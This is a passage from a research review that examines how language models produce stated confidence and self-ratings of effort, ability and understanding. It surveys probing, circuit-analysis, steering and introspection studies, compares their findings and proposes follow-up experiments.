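These results make it unlikely that the model picks its number purely out of habit, but they don't show whether it is monitoring itself or judging the answer as an outsider would. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model makes a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Another model could make such an evaluation by reading the same question and answer. Stated confidence was also no more accurate than token probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared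 with 0.75.

In the seven-rating study, the rating questions come before the answer, so any confidence signal after the answer could be a response to those questions.

### Why wrong answers get high numbers

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, searched for the parts of a model that raise its confidence in wrong answers. They studied two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced wrong answers with right ones and measured how this shifted the model's preference between high and low numbers. For the main analysis, they kept only the cases where the right answer sharply lowered confidence.

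They then estimated how much each connection between the network's components contributed to this shift. In tests on two sets of questions, the 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 1% of the total, reproduced at least 70% of the shift. Removing them eliminated about three-quarters of the preference for high numbers. The important components were mostly in the middle and later layers, and were largely the same for trivia and multiple-choice exam questions.

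This circuit mostly didn't respond to whether an answer was right. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen answered "architect". The researchers replaced such answers with the truth ("politician"), a synonym ("political leader"), a plausible mistake ("priest") or an unrelated phrase ("board game"). All four kinds of replacement lowered the confidence measure by between 7.7 and 8.7 points. The circuit seems to favour the answer the model itself chose, whatever the alternative. This could help explain Kim and Kang's finding that models give more confidence to the form of an answer they would have written themselves.

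The study's choice of cases limits this conclusion, because a circuit found where the correct answer lowers confidence is unlikely to be one that raises confidence in correct answers. In other cases, the correct answer raised confidence, and the same search found ten leading components there, none of which were among the leading components in the first set. Small models may therefore have one mechanism that favours their own answers and another that responds to correct ones, and the study mainly describes the first.

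Weakening the circuit by steering greatly improved calibration. On one set of trivia questions, the calibration error fell from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 for Llama. However, steering Llama one step further to reduce the error from 0.06 to 0.02 also worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. The answers were the same, so the ratings had probably become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In all four comparisons with standard corrections, a method that adjusts the finished numbers using marked answers achieved a lower calibration error than the best steering. The steering results are therefore more useful as evidence about the mechanism than as a practical way to improve calibration.

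*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) looks for the source of habitual ratings in the training data. For each rating, it finds ten training examples worded like the question and answer and ten worded like the statement of confidence, then compares their influence on the rating. Larger models did not depend more on the examples about the content than smaller models did, so habit may not fade as models grow. However, twenty examples are a tiny part of what shapes a model, and similar wording is a rough guide to which examples matter.

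### Accuracy and stated confidence in different directions

A model could be overconfident because it has no information about its likely errors, or because it has that information but doesn't use it when writing the number. Miao and Ungar (2026) argue for the second explanation in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They prompted Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B in three ways, asking each model to solve a problem, to rate its confidence without solving it, or to do both.

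One probe was trained to predict how often the model solved each question in 50 attempts, and another to predict its stated confidence. In Qwen, the accuracy probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual success rate. But the two probes pointed in nearly perpendicular directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. The probes came from different prompts, which could explain the low similarity, but a comparison using matched activations also found little more overlap than expected by chance.

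Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to correct the ratings. For each mathematics problem, the probe estimated the chance of success, and they steered the model towards the corresponding confidence. The calibration error fell from 15 to 4 percentage points for Llama, from 35 to 3 for Mistral and from 36 to 11 for Qwen. Steering can therefore control the number, but it may not be needed, because a developer who has the probe's estimate could display it directly.

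Miao and Ungar also report that the directions for confidence and accuracy align less when the model is asked to solve the problem as well as rate its confidence. Their cosine similarity was up to 0.26 with a prompt that asked only for confidence, but went as low as −0.63 with a prompt that also asked for a solution. Miao and Ungar attribute this to interference from reasoning. But they read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, and the prompt asked for the rating before the solution. The change must therefore have come from the instruction to solve the problem, not from the written solution.

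The accuracy probe also works before the model has answered. It may detect how hard a question is, which other models could also estimate, so its success doesn't show that a model has private information about its own errors.

### Correctness or commitment?

Stated confidence may mainly reflect whether the model will stand by its answer, rather than whether the answer is correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* tests this with eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 120B and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later, it was shown its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The model had not been told about this decision when it gave the rating.

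Stated confidence predicted the later decision better than it predicted correctness. Its AUROC was 0.16 higher for the decision, averaged over 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

A model that is 95% sure of a false claim will stand by it. So even if confidence is an honest estimate of correctness, it will predict the model's decision to stand by a claim better than it predicts whether the claim is true. To allow for this, the study removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. In the four models without a reasoning phase, what remained still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

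The same study probed Gemma 4 31B immediately after the answer, before the model saw the second request. The probe for the later decision had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.66 for the correctness probe. At the end of the question, before the model answered, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53, so the decision signal mostly arises once the model has an answer. Steering along a confidence direction, after removing the part it shared with token probabilities, also changed how often the model declined to show its answer.

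This is good evidence that stated confidence contains something that affects later behaviour but not accuracy. That something may be readiness to commit, but it could equally be a mistaken belief that the answer is right, which would also predict the model's decision but not whether the answer is right. Researchers could separate the two by announcing a large penalty for wrong answers before asking for the rating, which should lower readiness to commit but not the belief that the answer is right.

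### How far the studies agree

| Study | Models examined internally | Parameters (billions) | When the model gives its rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 | 3 and 7 | after answering |
| Miao and Ungar | Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama 3.1 | 7 to 8 | before answering |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, Magistral, Gemma 3 | 7 to 27 | after answering |
| *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* | Gemma 3, Gemma 4 | 27 and 31 | after answering |

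All four studies found internal signals that influence stated confidence or decisions based on it. In three of them, these signals were largely separate from those that accompany correct answers. Kumaran and colleagues describe a rich evaluation of the answer, while Zhao and colleagues describe a circuit that does not respond to whether the answer is right. These findings could both be true despite the apparent contradiction, because a rich evaluation can still be poor at detecting mistakes. Zhao and colleagues also intervened only at the last token before the rating, so they may have found the final part of the route that Kumaran and colleagues traced from the line break.

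Findings differ on how much information about errors goes unused. In Gemma 3 4B, before any confidence training, Cacioli found that stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55 on trivia, while a probe reached 0.81 in the planned setup and 0.84 in the best of six setups. Cacioli reads this, together with the other mechanistic studies, as a failure to put available information into words. But in Gemma 4 31B, the correctness probe reached only 0.66, about the same as a combination of the model's stated confidence and token probabilities, so there seems to have been little unused information. The difficulty of the questions, which came from SimpleQA, may explain this. The larger model may also make better use of the information it has.

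These studies looked inside only open-weight models with 31 billion parameters or fewer. Of those models, only Llama 3.2 3B was also in the seven-rating study, where its confidence ratings were almost useless.

### Do models have information about themselves that others lack?

To test whether a model is monitoring itself or judging itself as an outsider would, researchers have to compare it with an outsider. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) did this by training models to predict their own behaviour. A typical question was "What is the second character of your output?" for a prompt the model had not yet answered. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on many such facts about itself and GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On new sets of prompts, Llama's predictions of its own behaviour were 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's. When further training altered a model's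 behaviour, its predictions about itself changed accordingly.

Before this training, the models did no better than always guessing the most common response. After it, they still failed on tasks that required predicting long outputs, such as a story. A model could also succeed by silently producing the answer and then reading off its second character, which the researchers call self-simulation. The model would then be using information an outsider lacks, but it would not be monitoring how it produced the answer. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) therefore treats access to private information and computation about one's own processing as separate requirements.

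Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that GPT-4o may have done worse just because it differs from Llama. They argue that a fair comparison needs an outside model as similar as possible to the one being tested. They tested 21 open-weight models, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, and gave them no special training. In one experiment, they asked each model which of two sentences was better English and compared its response with the probabilities it assigned to the sentences. If a model can consult its own knowledge, its responses should match its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point. But the responses matched the probabilities of similar models about as well as the model's own.

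The two results can both be right. Training may teach a model to use information it doesn't normally use, and predicting its own next output is a different task from reporting the probability of a sentence. Still, trained models don't always have an advantage in predicting themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict their own behaviour and each other's, and each predicted the other as well as that model predicted itself.

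The most relevant question for self-ratings is whether a model can predict its own errors better than another model can. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B learned to predict whether an answer to an exam question was correct, given the question and the response. Qwen predicted Llama's errors better than Llama did. This is consistent with models judging their own answers as an outsider would, with the stronger judge doing better regardless of whose answers it is judging.

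Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, suspected that such comparisons miss a small advantage because models tend to fail on the same questions. They trained probes to predict whether Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2 9B would answer a question correctly, using activations recorded while either that model or another one read the question. Across all questions, another model's activations generally worked about as well as the model's own. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics questions. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% if the questions were factual, but no advantage if they were mathematical.

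This restriction puts the outsider at a disadvantage, because any signal about its own success is now misleading. The size of the advantage is hard to interpret as a result, but the advantage would be hard to explain if the activations contained only information about the question. Any model that can read an algebra problem can detect how difficult it is, whereas whether a model has memorised an obscure date is specific to that model.

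The same division appears in the seven-rating study, where ability and confidence ratings worked best on factual questions and effort ratings on reasoning tasks. Ability and confidence ratings may depend partly on how easily the model recalls a fact, while effort ratings may mostly reflect how hard the question looks. This division also weakens Miao and Ungar's argument, because they corrected confidence on mathematics problems, where another model's activations might have worked just as well.

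### What produces ratings of effort, ability and understanding?

No published study appears to have probed or steered a model's ratings of its own effort, ability or understanding. The closest is Martorell and Bianchi's work on affective states, which included ratings of focus. Other research has found internal signals that effort ratings could draw on, but did not ask models for such ratings.

The number may come from an internal estimate of the problem's difficulty. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models to predict the difficulty of mathematics and programming problems. The probes predicted difficulty for people well, with a rank correlation of about 0.88 on problems from a mathematics competition, but were much worse at predicting difficulty for language models, as measured by their performance. If effort ratings are based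 on this signal, they will mostly show how hard a problem would be for a person. That would fit the finding that effort ratings lose most of their predictive value once an outside model's difficulty ratings are available.

The number might also reflect how much reasoning the model is about to do. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that reasoning models encode how long their reasoning will be before they start, largely along a single direction, and that steering along this direction changes the length. This is the closest thing yet found to an internal measure of effort, but nobody has checked whether it influences how a model rates its effort when asked.

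Probes can also detect the psychological concepts behind the ratings in a model's activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) trained probes for appraisal dimensions, including pleasantness, in Llama 3.2 1B, and the probes worked well in the later layers. But the model was reading about events, not rating its own work, so the probes may measure only what it has learned about people.

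An experiment on GPT-OSS 20B could go beyond changing its reasoning setting and test the difficulty and length signals as competing explanations for its effort rating. The model would first answer a question and rate its effort only in a later message. Researchers would then repeat the question while steering either the length of its reasoning or, after the answer was finished, the difficulty signal. The results should differ depending on which explanation is correct.

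| Change | Rating reflects the work done | Rating reflects apparent difficulty | Rating reflects habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning on the same question | rises | stays the same | stays the same |
| Stronger difficulty signal after the answer | stays the same | rises | stays the same |
| New wording of the rating request | changes little | changes little | may change a lot |

To check whether the model was only judging the length of its reasoning text, researchers should have a second model read that text and estimate the effort. If the second model's estimates tracked the number of tokens as closely as the original model's ratings did, those ratings would add nothing to what an outside reader could infer from the text.

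Researchers could then copy activations from a long attempt into a short attempt at the same question, without changing the text. A higher effort rating would show that the model uses a stored signal. They should copy the activations of several tokens at once, since a reasoning model may spread the signal over its reasoning text, as Magistral seemed to do with its confidence signal. They should also ask for a confidence rating, because a signal that moved both ratings equally might not be specific to effort.

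Testing the ratings of understanding and ability would require other changes. For understanding, researchers could give the model the same mathematics problem in English and in a language it reads badly, which would alter its comprehension but not the mathematics. For ability, they could train it to do better at one kind of problem without mentioning its ability, much as Binder and colleagues altered behaviour and checked whether self-predictions followed. If the ability rating rose only for that kind of problem, and a second model without that training gave the same ratings as before, this would show that the rating depends on what the model can do.
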